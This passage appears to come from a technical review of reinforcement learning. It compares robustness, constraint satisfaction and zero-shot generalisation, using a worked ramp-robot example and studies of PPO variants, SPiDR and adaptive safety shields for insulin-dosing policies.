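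*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both performance and constraint satisfaction for five versions of PPO on a simulated robot arm that manipulates a drawer. The version with domain randomisation matched the 99.6 per cent performance of SPiDR, a method designed for both robustness and safety. But none of its episodes stayed within the cost budget for the arm's joint limits, compared with 84 per cent of SPiDR's. SPiDR also trains on randomised models, but adds to the cost of an action when those models predict different outcomes.

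Robust training thus didn't bring safety here. This is unsurprising, because plain domain randomisation doesn't take the cost into account, but the performance score gave no hint of the problem. The comparison doesn't show how much SPiDR's robustness contributed to its safety, since none of the five methods had a cost limit without also being designed for robustness. (SPiDR's 84 per cent is not necessarily a violation either. A policy can keep its expected cost under the limit and still exceed it in some episodes.)

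### Generalisation as an average over new environments

Kirk and colleagues describe a family of environments by a context c, which can be a friction coefficient, a patient's metabolism or the random seed that generates a level of a game. The context stays the same throughout an episode. The agent trains on some contexts and has to perform well on others, without any further training or data from them, which is why they call this "zero-shot" generalisation. Its performance is

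E over c drawn from p(c) of [ expected return of π in context c ],

where p(c) is the distribution of test contexts. (They call the model a contextual MDP. Its abbreviation, CMDP, is also the usual one for a constrained MDP.)

In Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels, the agent typically trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full distribution of levels. An agent that memorises the 200 training levels can fail on the others. Iyengar's planner does not face this problem because it is given the whole uncertainty set in advance.

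The policy with the best average may have a poor worst case. Suppose the ramp robot will work at many sites. A fast climb succeeds with probability 0.95 at 95 per cent of them, and with probability 0.2 at the rest, where the ramp is tiled. Averaged over the sites, always going fast earns 9.1 and always going slow earns 7. The fast robot therefore generalises better, although it earns only 2 on a tiled ramp.

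Researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. If the fast robot trained only on untiled ramps, its gap is 9.5 − 9.1, or about 0.4. The slow robot's gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues warn that a random policy is also likely to have a gap of zero, and recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance.

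Their description of robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation is true of the general topic but not of their formula, which averages over contexts weighted by p(c). The average would equal the worst case only if p(c) put all its weight on the most harmful context, and which context is most harmful depends on the policy. For Xu and colleagues, certifying robustness concerns the worst possible shift, while certifying generalisation concerns a natural one.

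Generalisation also includes changes that nobody would model as an adversary's choice. In one example from Kirk and colleagues, the context includes a self-driving car's destination, which the car knows. The aim is for the car to drive well to each new destination, and this doesn't require a single route that is acceptable for all of them.

### Agents that adapt after deployment

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote Wikipedia's description of robustness as the ability to resist change "without adapting its initial stable configuration". On that view, an agent that keeps learning isn't robust, however well it performs. The mathematical definitions are less strict. Most apply to a fixed policy, but Iyengar's allows the policy to depend on the whole past, so the policy can be a fixed rule for learning from experience. Kirk and colleagues likewise allow an agent to adapt within an episode.

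When the scoring starts matters more. Suppose the robot makes 100 climbs at one site and doesn't know whether the ramp is tiled. An adaptive robot makes five fast climbs, then keeps going fast if at least three succeed and goes slow otherwise. The table gives the expected totals.

| Robot | Reward, untiled | Reward, tiled | Slides, untiled | Slides, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 950 | 200 | 5 | 80 |
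| Always slow | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 950 | 647 | 5 | 8.4 |

The adaptive robot guarantees 647, slightly less than the slow robot, but earns much more on an untiled ramp. It seems reasonable to call it robust if 647 is good enough. But if the limit is 5 slides in 100 climbs, it isn't safe on a tiled ramp, and nearly half of its slides there occur during the five trial climbs.

Xu and colleagues' definition of generalisation allows the agent to learn in the test environment and measures its performance after a given number of steps. This would leave out any failures during those steps, so for a claim of robustness or safety, measurement should start at the first step of deployment.

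Kirk and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring a policy that works without further learning. An agent that will keep learning still has to be reasonably good at the start to be safe to deploy. In high-stakes uses, people may also have to verify or audit the policy, which is expensive and would probably have to be repeated after every update.

Some systems keep the policy fixed and adapt a separate safety check. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses the term *adaptive shielding* for a check that relies on hidden physical parameters that the system estimates while a robot is working. Kwon and colleagues built a shield for their diabetes policies. Its prediction model adjusts to each patient's recent data and forecasts blood glucose for the policy's most likely actions. The shield then lowers the probability of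 actions predicted to push glucose too low or too high.

Kwon and colleagues report that the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent for two of the stronger algorithms, without retraining the policies. The system as a whole adapts, so auditing only the policy would miss part of what determines the patient's treatment. The shield does not guarantee that glucose stays within the limits. Although glucose becomes dangerously low at 70 mg/dL, the shield switches off its forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
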